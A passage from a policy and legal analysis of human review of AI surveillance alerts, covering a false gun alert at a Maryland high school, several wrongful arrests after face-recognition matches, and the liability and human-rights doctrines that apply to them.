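If a reviewer doesn't decide in time, police will stop the flagged person under a rule that only lets the reviewer veto stops, but not under one that requires the reviewer's approval. A force that can't afford enough reviewers can still protect innocent people by requiring approval, although it will miss more of the people it wants to find.

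### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

The schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, began using Omnilert, a program that searches camera footage for guns, in 2023. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says that trained safety staff in the central office validate or cancel each alert, and notify the police if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for awareness. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended the system by stressing that the software looks for certain features "and then humans have to verify them".

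On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of crisps. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun, with a confidence score of 90 percent, according to the complaint in a later lawsuit, described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The company's monitoring team looked at the image and forwarded it within seconds, a spokesperson said in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*.

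The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. Two school safety officials and a police sergeant, who had the authority to reject it, recognised the mistake when they reviewed it and had cancelled the alert by 7:06.

Meanwhile, the principal had opened the alert from a text message and was enlarging the picture on a phone. Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that someone doing this could overlook the text announcing the cancellation, The Baltimore Banner reports. The principal tried to reach safety staff and then, at 7:17, contacted the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school. The officer called the local precinct because it was after school hours. According to the complaint, dispatchers sent officers at 7:21. The first arrived at 7:23, at least 17 minutes after the cancellation.

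The complaint says officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* says the police detained all four but searched only one. The police found no gun. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, Lon Engel, a lawyer for the teenagers, puts the number of false alerts across the county at 12 a day. Checking them at 90 seconds each would take 18 minutes a day, so overwork doesn't explain the failure. A required approval protects people only if nobody can bypass it. The central office did its job by cancelling the alert, but the principal could still set off a police response by contacting an officer.

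The principal's doubt was also lost as the message was passed on. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, summarising an Ars Technica report, says the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. The officers who came to the school were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The teenagers' lawyers allege that the officers also had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns. If so, they missed the last chance to catch the error before confronting him.

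Engel says that the principal overrode the cancellation and asks whether she had the authority to do so. According to the inspector general, she had not noticed the cancellation. If she overrode it, the schools need a clearer rule about who may reopen a cancelled alert, but such a rule would not have helped if she missed it, because she thought the alert was still open. The district's spokesperson initially said that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that administrators should work directly with the central office. If the spokesperson could get the rule wrong, a principal who believed a pupil had a gun might well do the same.

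Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them from the police department. The inspector general recommended that the schools review how many people get these messages, and a rough calculation supports this. Three of the fifteen cancelled the alert, leaving twelve who might act on it by mistake. At 12 false alerts a day, a 180-day school year would produce 2,160. If each of twelve such recipients had a one in 10,000 chance per alert of missing the cancellation and calling the police, the county could expect two or three mistaken responses a year.

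The inspector general also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that the schools train senior staff and police twice a year. The app would probably help more if it showed the cancellation beside the picture, because a principal could then see it without having to remember training from months earlier. Investigators heard that administrators had been trained before the system went live, but found no attendance records to confirm it.

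Neither measure gives the reviewers a way to recall officers who are already on their way. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a summary of the case by the teenagers' lawyers, proposes a more direct remedy, in which cancellations would go automatically into the police dispatch system and dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending anyone. At Kenwood, this could have stopped the response at 7:21 even though the principal, the school's officer and the precinct all failed to stop it.

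An Omnilert spokesperson said that the system "operated as designed" and that the company's involvement ended when the alert was marked as resolved. The software may have worked as designed, but the police response had not yet begun at that point.

### Eighty-six days for Jalil Richardson

When a false match leads to a warrant, the mistake can pass through several agencies, each with less reason than the last to reconsider it. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park and then learned it was stolen. A deputy used surveillance video and a fake Georgia identity card to search for the seller, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*. The software returned Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match.

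Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, about 400 miles away. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. Investigators showed a photo line-up to a witness and the witness's brother. Prosecutors told Action News Jax that the match and two eyewitness identifications had established probable cause. But the witnesses may only have confirmed a resemblance, as with Dillon's line-up.

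The detective could have ended the matter before the warrant by checking with Richardson's employer. Richardson says nobody contacted him or found out whether he had been in Florida. The sheriff's office says it is wrong to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor, although the line-up is the only other investigative step *Reason* could identify.

Because there was a warrant, the police in Charlotte only had to confirm that Richardson was the man it named, and he was. They did not have to decide whether he had sold the car. Courts in the state where an arrest takes place also generally leave guilt or innocence to the state that wants the suspect. An officer in Charlotte could therefore have checked Richardson's identity perfectly and still not corrected the mistake.

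Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina. Florida then extradited him and held him for another 53 days while his lawyer, according to Atlanta Black Star, tried to prove that police had identified the wrong man. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. More than a third of his detention had passed before he reached the city where prosecutors were handling the case.

Richardson's time cards were as good an alibi on the first day as on the eighty-sixth, but getting them to someone who could act on them had become much harder. Angela Lipps was in a similar position after US Marshals arrested her in Tennessee on a warrant from Fargo. The ACLU of Georgia includes her arrest in its list of wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition.

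A police force could make mistakes easier to correct by naming someone on every such warrant who must examine alibi evidence within a day and, if it holds up, ask for the suspect's release. It should also check where the suspect was at the time of the crime before asking another state to arrest him. The second measure is better because it could prevent the detention, while the first can only shorten it.

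### What a later remedy can restore

If a traffic office fines the wrong motorist, it can cancel the notice or refund the money with interest. The motorist loses some time and may have been short of money for a while, but the main harm is reversible. Reviewing fines after they are issued can therefore work reasonably well if people know they can complain and the office answers quickly. It doesn't help a motorist who pays a mistaken fine without questioning it.

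Detention is only partly reversible. Prosecutors could release Richardson, and a court might award him compensation, but nobody could give him back the 86 days. He told Action News Jax that he had also lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. Dropping the charges does not itself restore any of these. He might recover some of them, but each may involve a different employer, landlord or court.

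Other harms depend on when a person is detained. If officers stop a woman on her way to a march because of a false face match and release her three hours later, she has lost very little time compared with Richardson's case, but she has missed the march. An apology can't undo that, which is one reason facial recognition at protests needs an effective check before officers stop anyone.

Mistakes are hardest to correct when police use force. According to the lawsuit cited in The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, one officer at Kenwood told the teenagers, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." If one of the boys had panicked and an officer had fired, it would have made no difference that three officials had cancelled the alert 17 minutes earlier. No one fired, but Allen's grandfather said the following month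 that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him.

The harder a harm is to reverse, the earlier a reviewer's refusal has to take effect. An agency could reasonably let a machine issue a parking fine and correct it on appeal. It could not defend an armed response that way, because an appeal can't undo an injury. The same agency may therefore need a complaints desk to handle fines and a dispatcher who can recall officers from an armed response.

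### When stopping is the mistake

Delay can also cause irreversible harm if the gun is real. Omnilert defends its cautious design on the grounds that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. In January 2025, its system failed to detect a gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in Tennessee. Landymore's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a survivor has sued the company. No reviewer had an alert to cancel in that case, but a reviewer who wrongly cancelled one could leave a school just as unprotected.

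Fewer than 1 percent of Omnilert's alerts in Baltimore County required anyone to notify the police. Someone who cancels more than 99 of every 100 alerts may start to cancel them by habit, which would be most dangerous when there was a real gun.

Limiting the number of people who receive alerts also carries a risk. When a gunman approached a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, the principal triggered an alert, but it did not adequately warn the staff. The gunman killed 21 people. According to Good Morning America, a Texas legislative committee concluded that more could probably have been done to protect people if the alert had reached more teachers sooner. At Kenwood, the alert reached somebody who should not have acted on it, but a school that responded by cutting its contact list could make a disaster like Uvalde worse.

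One compromise is to send unreviewed alerts to a few trained people and validated ones to everyone. At Kenwood's speed, this would delay the wider warning by up to two minutes, a serious drawback if someone has started shooting. An alert from a teacher who has seen the gun could still go to everyone immediately, because it doesn't depend on software interpreting a picture.

The teenagers want the court to go further and bar the county from using Omnilert until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. It is unclear how much safety the schools would lose during such a pause. Councilman Julian Jones, who had called for a review, said that officials showed him cases where the system had helped prevent bad outcomes, but the schools' public statement includes no details or numbers. Pausing live facial recognition for an afternoon is easier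 to defend, because the police can look for most of the wanted people again the next day.

A cancellation can be made effective without switching the cameras off or slowing the response much. A dispatcher could check an alert's status in seconds, whereas at Kenwood at least 11 minutes passed between the cancellation and the principal's message to the school's officer. The lawyers' proposal that designated reviewers must agree before anyone overrides a cancellation is riskier. A principal who can see a gun through the window should call the police at once, whatever the central office has decided. But if she has only the picture that the reviewers have already rejected, she should speak to them first.

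If she can't reach them, the police could still send someone to look. A dispatcher could tell the officers that the report came from an AI alert, that three people had examined the picture and cancelled the alert, and that the principal was still worried. The officers would then have good reason to keep their guns holstered as they approached the boys.

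## Who is liable when the reviewer could not prevent the harm

Three reviewers correctly cancelled the alert at Kenwood High School, and armed police still came for the four teenagers. People who sue over a mistake like this might sue the reviewer, a supervisor, the police force, the company that supplied the system or the state, but they have to prove a specific claim against whichever defendant they choose. A reviewer who lacked authority, understanding or power may have a good excuse, but that doesn't automatically make anyone else liable.

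### The moral crumple zone

M.C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" (2019) describes a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, shielding the organisations behind it. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force.

Elish's claim is about operators who had only limited control, so a lawsuit against a detective supports it only if the detective's control was limited too. The investigator in Jacksonville Beach had more than seven months to find out where Robert Dillon had been, so blaming him would hardly be scapegoating. Elish's metaphor better fits an officer who has 20 seconds to judge a match before the passer-by reaches him. Blame also differs from liability, because US law protects individual officers so well that one may lose his reputation over an arrest while the person he arrested recovers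 no damages from him.

### A detective in Kentucky

On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused because she or he thought the man's driving licence was fake. The man left, but the bank's cameras had recorded his face clearly. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, in the Argentine legal newspaper Diario Judicial, describes the lawsuit that followed. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the video through face recognition software, which returned a mugshot and a Facebook profile in another name. The mugshot showed Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. According to Osorio, he and the man at the bank were both black men with facial hair, but their heads, features, haircuts and complexions differed.

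Kilmer swore in a criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot using investigative tools and that it matched the video. A court issued a warrant based on his complaint. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he spent 15 days in custody before he got bail in Kentucky. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after Osorio showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man was at the bank.

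Osorio sued Kilmer under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people claim damages from anyone who violates their constitutional rights while using state authority. Kilmer's first defence was the warrant. A warrant that looks valid normally defeats a claim for false arrest, because a judge has approved the arrest. This defence fails if the officer obtained the warrant by making false or misleading statements, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and those statements were material. To test whether they were material, a court removes them and asks whether the rest would still have justified an arrest. Without them, Kilmer's complaint described the crime but did not connect Osorio with it.

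Kilmer relied on an earlier case in which officers had not committed a false arrest merely by failing to verify information. Judge S. Chad Meredith distinguished it because nobody in that case had accused the officer of misleading the judge, and because the unchecked information had come from an FBI file. Meredith thought that not checking the FBI's work was quite different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI system's output.

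The second defence was qualified immunity, a doctrine courts created to spare officials from paying damages personally unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. A claimant usually has to find an earlier ruling on similar facts to show that any reasonable officer would have known the conduct was unlawful. This puts the first people harmed by a new technology at a disadvantage, because no court has yet ruled on it. Kilmer argued that Osorio had cited no case forbidding an officer to base probable cause on face recognition alone.

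Meredith rejected the argument on 6 November 2026. Earlier cases barred officers from establishing probable cause with unreliable evidence or obtaining an arrest through recklessly false statements. Even without those cases, he said, the violation would have been obvious. He imagined a detective who walks down the street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, whether each passer-by robbed a bank. The detective then seeks a warrant for the first person who gets a "yes" and tells the judge that he used "investigative tools".

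A detective who relies on either the toy or the software without checking can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The comparison is a little unfair, since the toy answers at random and a face search usually finds people who resemble the culprit, but according to Osorio this result didn't even look right. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Meredith's general rule that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

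The ruling does not establish that Kilmer did any of this. He asked for judgment on the written claims alone, so Meredith had to treat Osorio's version of the facts as true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he could still get immunity if the evidence shows that he did more than Osorio alleges. Other courts are free to disagree with a single trial judge.

The case is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. If the allegations are true, Kilmer had the authority to reject the match, a clear picture that contradicted it, and months to call Nebraska. The worst part of his conduct was telling the court so little about how he had found his suspect, and the software had little to do with that.

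### Ignorance as a defence

Porcha Woodruff lost a similar claim. Detroit police arrested her in February 2023, partly because of a face search, for a carjacking she had not committed. She was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that Judge Judith Levy found the arrest troubling but dismissed the suit against the officer who had prepared the warrant. Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer had not immediately known of evidence that would have ruled her out.

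The officer's knowledge matters so much because carelessness isn't enough to defeat a warrant. In a case about a search, the Second Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, restated the rule that omissions count only if the officer meant to mislead the judge or recklessly disregarded the risk of doing so. Suppose one detective believes that a 93 percent match means a 93 percent chance of guilt and reports it that way, while another knows better and hides the source. The suspect could spend the same time in jail in both cases, but only the second detective is likely to be liable.

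That is fair to the detectives, since deceiving a judge is worse than misunderstanding a number. But the reviewer's lack of understanding, which helped cause the suspect's arrest, also becomes the reviewer's defence. A lack of authority or power can also be a defence. The Charlotte police who arrested Jalil Richardson on a Florida warrant had no say over whether he was guilty, and a claim against them would probably fail because the warrant appeared valid and named him.

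A written policy makes it harder for an officer to plausibly claim ignorance. Under Florence's policy, face recognition was only a guide and could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Meredith treated this as a warning that Kilmer had ignored. The same policy would help the city if Osorio sued it, because the city could argue that it had forbidden what the detective did. A force can therefore shift a good deal of legal risk to its detectives with one line in a manual, whether or not it gives them the time and training to comply. This shift is closer to Elish's idea than anything Kilmer is accused of. The line is still worth including because it gives detectives accurate guidance and claimants a way to overcome the detectives' immunity.

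### The sergeant on the phone in Reno

The reviewer in Reno, Nevada, had doubts and consulted his supervisor. In September 2023 the face recognition system at the Peppermill casino flagged Jason Killinger, a truck driver, as a "100 percent" match for a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Security staff stopped him and called the police. Killinger carried several identity documents, including a Nevada driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's.

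The officer, Richard Jager, phoned Sergeant Carl DeSantis about the conflict. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, DeSantis told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity. Jager suggested that Killinger might have an accomplice at the state's motor vehicles department. That suggestion makes some sense if "100 percent" means certainty, because a genuine-looking licence in another name must then be fake. If an officer reads the score that way, no document the suspect carries can correct the mistake. Killinger spent about 11 hours in custody, four of them in handcuffs.

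A supervisor is not liable under Section 1983 just for being in charge. The claimant has to show what the supervisor personally did, such as ordering an unlawful arrest or knowingly letting one continue. DeSantis's instruction is the kind of act that might qualify. It also reversed the legal order, since police need probable cause before an arrest and may not arrest someone to find out whether they have it. But when two people share a decision like this, each has a partial excuse. DeSantis, too, could claim qualified immunity, and might argue that he had relied on the officer who was looking at the man and his licence. Jager could point to the instruction, although an order doesn't protect an officer who carries out a plainly unlawful arrest.

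After the arrest, a lawyer in the city prosecutor's office couldn't confirm that Killinger was the banned man and referred the question to Detective Monique Sheahan. She compared him with police footage of the man who had received the trespass notice and saw that they were different people. She also found no evidence of a conspiracy at the motor vehicles department. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* cites court records showing that she was then ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. Her review came too late to prevent the harm, but whoever gave the order blocked a report that could have explained it to Killinger and warned other officers.

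### Suing the city

IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest* reports that Killinger first sued Jager, and Judge Miranda Du later let him add the City of Reno. He needed more than Jager's mistake to add the city, because the US Supreme Court held in *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) that Section 1983 does not make a city liable merely because it employs the person who violated someone's rights. The city itself must have caused the violation through an official policy, a custom so settled that it amounts to one, or a failure to train that shows deliberate indifference to people's rights. A city cannot claim qualified immunity, so a claimant who meets this test avoids the argument that Kilmer used.

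The amended complaint relies on custom and training. Wilkins, in *Man Suing City After AI Camera Flags Him For Wrongful Arrest*, quotes its allegation that the arrest resulted from "a widespread custom and practice" and was not the work of a rogue employee. Jager supported this when he testified that he had made such arrests up to hundreds of times and that the department's custom was to accept the casino's matches. Reno had no written policy on face recognition.

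In a deposition in January 2026, Jager also took full responsibility and said that the match had needed corroboration and had none. On its own, this would help the city a great deal, because it makes the arrest sound like one officer's lapse, but his evidence about the hundreds of other arrests removes much of that benefit. He had done the same thing many times before with the department's approval, so he was hardly departing from its practice.

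The complaint alleges "thousands of unlawful arrests" across the department, but that is the lawyers' figure, and it depends on what makes an arrest unlawful. If only arrests of the wrong person count, Killinger has to show how often the casino's system was mistaken. His policing expert argues more broadly that the arrest would have broken Nevada law even if Killinger had been the banned man. On that view, every arrest made in the same way was unlawful, however accurate the software. This argument adds little to Killinger's claim against Jager, since he was the wrong man anyway, but it could make a great difference to his claim against the city.

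The evidence on accuracy is contradictory. The casino's security director estimated that around 10 percent of alerts were false, while a former guard swore that it was nearer half, common enough for staff to joke about it. He described up to a dozen false alerts a day with 100 percent scores, some of which matched people who looked nothing alike. His testimony is evidence of what casino staff knew, but Killinger has to prove what the city knew or plainly should have known. The city's lawyers say that its officers thought the system so reliable that they asked the casino for help in identifying suspects. This supports the claim that officers customarily relied on the matches, but it also suggests that the department had not noticed the errors.

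Public statements by police chiefs can help prove knowledge. An ACLU complaint against Detroit quotes the city's former police chief, James Craig, saying that the technology used by itself would misidentify people "96 percent of the time". This sounds like a rough impression, not a measurement, but a chief who believes it can't easily claim he saw no need for training. Such a remark must come before the arrest in question to show that the city ignored a known danger. Reason reports that in 2025 the Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, told a broadcaster he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered a face match as probable cause. Richardson was detained after that, so his lawyers could use the remark to show that the sheriff understood the risk, though the office would reply that its detectives also had a line-up.

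By October 2026 Killinger's lawyers had asked Du to find Reno liable without a trial. If she refuses, a jury could still find the city liable. The argument would be simpler in England and Wales, where a chief constable is liable for officers' unlawful conduct on duty and the claimant doesn't have to prove a bad policy. Sheahan's finding alone would have greatly strengthened Killinger's claim there.

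### The supplier's warning

Suppliers usually reply that they told the police to check. Dillon's lawyers also sued the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the face database that produced his name and is now open to 221 agencies. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that the office answered that its results are never "matches" and that the agency using them must investigate independently. In an Ohio murder case, a defence lawyer found a similar disclaimer on results from Clearview AI. He told News 5 Cleveland, for *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*, that the disclaimer forbids using the results in court.

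To recover from a supplier in an ordinary negligence or product liability claim, the person arrested would generally have to show that a fault in the product or its instructions caused the harm. A warning weakens both parts of the claim, because it makes the instructions look adequate and lets the supplier argue that the arrest resulted from a detective's decision to ignore them. The supplier's insistence on a human reviewer can therefore become its best defence. This applies Elish's claim to legal liability, and it holds even if the supplier acts in good faith.

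The defence is reasonable when the reviewer could have followed the warning. Kilmer could have investigated further, and it would be odd to make a software company pay because he hadn't. The defence is much weaker when a supplier requires human verification but sells the product for a setting where nobody has time for it. It is also much weaker when the supplier's screen shows "100 percent" beside two people who don't look alike, because the score contradicts the disclaimer and the officer is far more likely to see the score.

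The Peppermill casino's role was between that of a supplier and a user, since it ran the software and called the police. It settled with Killinger on undisclosed terms before any court had decided whether a public body owed him anything. The settlement gives later claimants no ruling to cite.

### Claims against the state

American states are harder to sue than cities because the Constitution largely shields them from damages claims in federal court. The people whom Michigan's MIDAS program accused of benefit fraud without human review also had no reviewer to blame and no careless official whose state of mind they could examine. The state later promised to involve a human in every finding. This may well prevent errors, but it will also let the unemployment agency point to a human reviewer in future cases. If that reviewer merely approves what the program produces, claimants could be worse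 off than before.

In 2020, Spain's National High Court held the interior ministry liable for failing to protect the woman whose risk the Civil Guard had lowered to "not appreciated". Spanish law allows people to claim from the state for harm caused by a failing public service without proving that a particular officer acted recklessly. Because the officers had rated her risk lower than the software did, the court did not have to decide who is liable when officers follow a score that is too low. Whether the error came from the officers or the software should matter less in Spain than in the United States, because the ministry is responsible for both the software and the police procedure. A family would still have to show that the state owed the victim better protection and that it would probably have made a difference.

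### Keeping the evidence out of court

A court can also respond to a bad search by barring the prosecution from using what the police found. The defendant needs only to show that the police broke the rules in obtaining the evidence, and does not have to identify someone who should pay, as a claimant in a damages suit must.

In February 2024 someone robbed and shot Blake Story in Cleveland, Ohio, and Story walked home and died there. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) recounts that a camera had recorded the attack, but too unclearly for police to identify anyone. Five days later, a shop camera filmed a man whom detectives suspected. A regional intelligence centre ran that video through Clearview AI, which led to Qeyeon Tolbert. The Record reports that detectives got a warrant for Tolbert's apartment and found a gun.

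The detective's sworn statement did not mention face recognition. It said only that police had "received an identification" from the centre, according to a brief described in *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) by NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers. The search had returned photographs of several people, and the centre had warned the detective that the result was only a lead. Judge Richard McMonagle excluded the evidence in January 2025. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that he compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough on its own for probable cause.

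Unlike an anonymous informant, software can be tested to measure how often it is wrong, which might favour the police. A detective who gave the judge the tested error rate, the quality of the image and the list of other candidates would have offered much more than a tip. McMonagle's comparison was fair because the judge who issued the warrant received none of this.

An appeals court ordered McMonagle to reconsider the exclusion because he had not properly stated his reasons, Bloomberg Law reports. The case returned to the appeals court in 2026, and the defence lawyers filed a brief asking it to uphold the exclusion, arguing that the detective had deliberately or recklessly misled the judge. Tolbert is still contesting the murder charge.

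Excluding evidence gives police a strong reason to be honest, since a detective who hides a face search may lose the gun as evidence. But it works best for people the police may have been right to suspect, and does almost nothing for people like Osorio and Richardson. Police searching an innocent man's home are unlikely to find evidence worth excluding, and his complaint is about the days he spent in jail.

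### Judges who trust the technology

A judge who signs a warrant is also a reviewer, and a detective who hides a face search keeps the judge from understanding the evidence at the time of signing. Randal Reid spent six days in a Georgia jail over handbags stolen in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The warrant was based on "a credible source", which was Clearview AI. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the same judge had signed warrants against two other people for the same theft, also based on "a credible source". The judge could not have questioned an algorithm that nobody had mentioned, but could have asked who the source was. The sheriff's office later paid $200,000 to settle Reid's lawsuit.

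Critics think that judges defer too readily even when they know about the technology. Judges often trust an officer's assessment because of the officer's training and experience. That reason doesn't apply when the officer is only passing on what software produced, yet courts may trust the software just as much without asking how reliable it is. Sheriffs and prosecutors then cite the judge's approval as proof that the system works. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (The Florida Trib, 2026) describes a case, approved by both a judge and prosecutors, against a Jacksonville supermarket manager accused of soliciting a child online. The software had correctly identified him from photographs sent to an undercover officer, but the sender was impersonating him with photographs copied from the internet. No police officer, prosecutor or judge had established who was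 using the account.

Several judges in late 2026 were much less deferential. Meredith refused to treat AI output like an FBI file. In Oklahoma, Judge Sara Hill ruled that an officer violated a woman's rights by looking up her travel history in a network of number plate cameras, apparently because her car had California plates. TechRadar's *Flock’s network is a form of ‘indiscriminate mass surveillance,’ judge rules* reports that Hill rejected earlier opinions that treated such searches as harmless because the cameras filmed public places. Hill ruled this way even though the officer had found 91 pounds of methamphetamine in the car.

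An Arizona court went further, perhaps too far, when it released a drunk-driving suspect. A state trooper reported stopping a driver who was doing over 100 miles an hour, smelled of alcohol and had open containers in the car. The report ended with a notice that AI had helped write it from the trooper's own account. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* reports that Commissioner Daniel Fenzel released the man because he couldn't tell which parts the software had written and therefore couldn't determine probable cause. Prosecutors later charged the driver.

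Fenzel had a real difficulty because the original account wasn't in the file. But the trooper had disclosed the software, and his suspect went free for a time. Detectives in Kentucky, Ohio and Louisiana didn't mention the software and got their warrants. Officers who compare these outcomes could conclude that saying nothing is safer. Courts can correct that impression by asking honest officers for more detail, as Fenzel might have done, and by reserving their harshest response for officers who conceal the tool.

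### When nobody has to answer

Suppose a detective receives a face match and arranges a line-up, and an honest witness picks the lookalike. The detective tells the judge everything, including that the match came from software. The judge signs the warrant, and an innocent man spends three months in jail. Under American law, each possible defendant may have a complete answer:

- The detective misled nobody and had a witness and a judge's approval, so he was negligent at worst.
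- The supervisor took no part in the decision.
- The city required corroboration, and the detective had obtained some. If the court finds that there was probable cause, there was also no unlawful arrest for the city to have caused.
- The supplier warned that its result was only a lead.
- The judge and the prosecutor are immune from damages for their official decisions.

In this case the suspect bears the harm, and the reviewer also escapes blame. Elish's metaphor of the "moral crumple zone" doesn't cover this outcome, which may be at least as common as the one she describes.

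A state could compensate a man who was wrongly jailed without deciding that anybody was at fault, as Spanish law comes close to doing. Witnesses pick innocent people even without software, and police could hardly work if every honest mistake led to a lawsuit. That is a good reason to protect detectives, but a much weaker one for leaving the jailed man uncompensated, since the public benefits from the searches that turn out to be right. The cost would be small relative to police budgets. At the $200,000 that Reid received, compensating all fifteen people on the ACLU's list would cost $3 million, though the true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher.

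Some people never find out that face recognition was used to identify them. The Washington Post's *‘That wasn’t me’* reports that Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she said she had never visited. A bank's investigator had identified her through face recognition and told the police in Montgomery County, who did not disclose the match when they sought charges. An officer told her during questioning in July 2021 that it was "very obvious" she was the woman in the pictures. When she learned years later how they had found her, the three-year limit for suing had passed. One of the other police departments involved said that a judicial officer independently reviews all charges for probable cause. A fairer rule would start the three years on the day the police tell someone about the face search.

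## Whether rules, senior approval and outside checks can make up for a weak reviewer

Damages can't give anyone back months spent in jail, so people need safeguards that work earlier. A police force can point to several that don't depend on the reviewer, such as publishing rules on whom it looks for and where, requiring a senior officer's approval, testing the software and keeping the watchlist up to date. On this view, no one should expect one officer with 20 seconds and two photographs to make the whole operation lawful.

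The law accepts something similar in ordinary policing. The officers who arrested Jalil Richardson in Charlotte did not have to weigh the evidence against him, because there was a warrant from Florida. His 86 days in custody show the risk of relying on an earlier check, but few people would want every arresting officer to reassess the evidence behind a warrant. An institution can also measure how often the software is wrong over millions of faces, which no individual reviewer can do. Human rights law supports this argument, because courts applying it examine the rules around a power as well as the person who uses it.

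### "In accordance with the law"

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. When someone complains that the police have breached it, a British court first asks whether the police interfered with that person's private life. Taking a photograph in a public place generally doesn't count as interference, but live facial recognition does, because the software extracts biometric data from each face, even if it deletes the data almost at once. The court then asks whether the interference was "in accordance with the law". If it wasn't, the force loses, however sensibly its officers behaved. Otherwise, the court considers whether the interference was proportionate, meaning roughly whether the benefit justified the intrusion.

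To pass, the police need a legal basis for what they do and rules that people can find and understand. The use of the power must also be foreseeable. Holgate and Farbey explain in the 2026 judgment that the rules must be clear enough about when and against whom the police may act to prevent decisions based on "whim, caprice, malice". People don't have to be able to predict where the van will be on a particular day. A force's own published policy can supply these rules if it operates within a wider legal framework and there are effective ways to enforce it. More intrusive powers require more precise rules.

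Two stop-and-search cases show how much the rules can matter. In *Gillan* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach in the use of a British terrorism law that let officers search people without suspecting them of anything. The guidance told officers how to carry out a search but not when one was justified, so the choice could rest on a hunch. In *Roberts* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld a power to search for knives and other weapons. The police needed reasonable grounds, backed by evidence, for using the power, could use it only in a defined area for a limited time, and had to keep a written record. The officers in *Roberts* may have had no better judgment than those in *Gillan*. Even so, the rules did not replace the officer on the street, who still had to tell the person what he was looking for and why.

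### A claimant whom the police never stopped

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, says he came within ten feet of a South Wales Police van on a busy shopping street in Cardiff on 21 December 2017 and saw no warning signs. The cameras were comparing passers-by with three watchlists, which held 919 entries in total. They produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests. Bridges says the cameras also caught him the following March outside a defence exhibition, where protests in earlier years had led to disorder. He wasn't on a watchlist, and no officer spoke to him on either occasion.

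In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal reversed a 2019 High Court ruling for the police because the force's rules left individual officers too much choice over whom to look for and where. One document allowed the watchlist to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested the police. On location, the force could point only to a statement that it had used the cameras at every type of event, from concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas. That statement set no limit on where the force could use them. A fairly senior officer, the Silver Commander, normally chose the location, but the judges did not think that rank made up for the lack of a rule to guide the choice.

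The judges rejected Bridges's argument that the two deployments were disproportionate, because their effect on him was negligible, but the force had still acted unlawfully. A better reviewer could not have changed this. The software immediately deleted the data of anyone it did not match, so no reviewer would have seen Bridges's face. This deletion kept people from seeing the data and was one of the most important safeguards in the case. The Court of Appeal called it "crucial".

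### The "human failsafe"

In 2019 the High Court had also been reassured that an officer checked each match, calling the check an "important failsafe". Bridges had complained that the force never properly considered whether its software might be less accurate for women or for people from ethnic minorities. The public sector equality duty legally requires public bodies to consider such effects before they adopt a policy and while it is in use.

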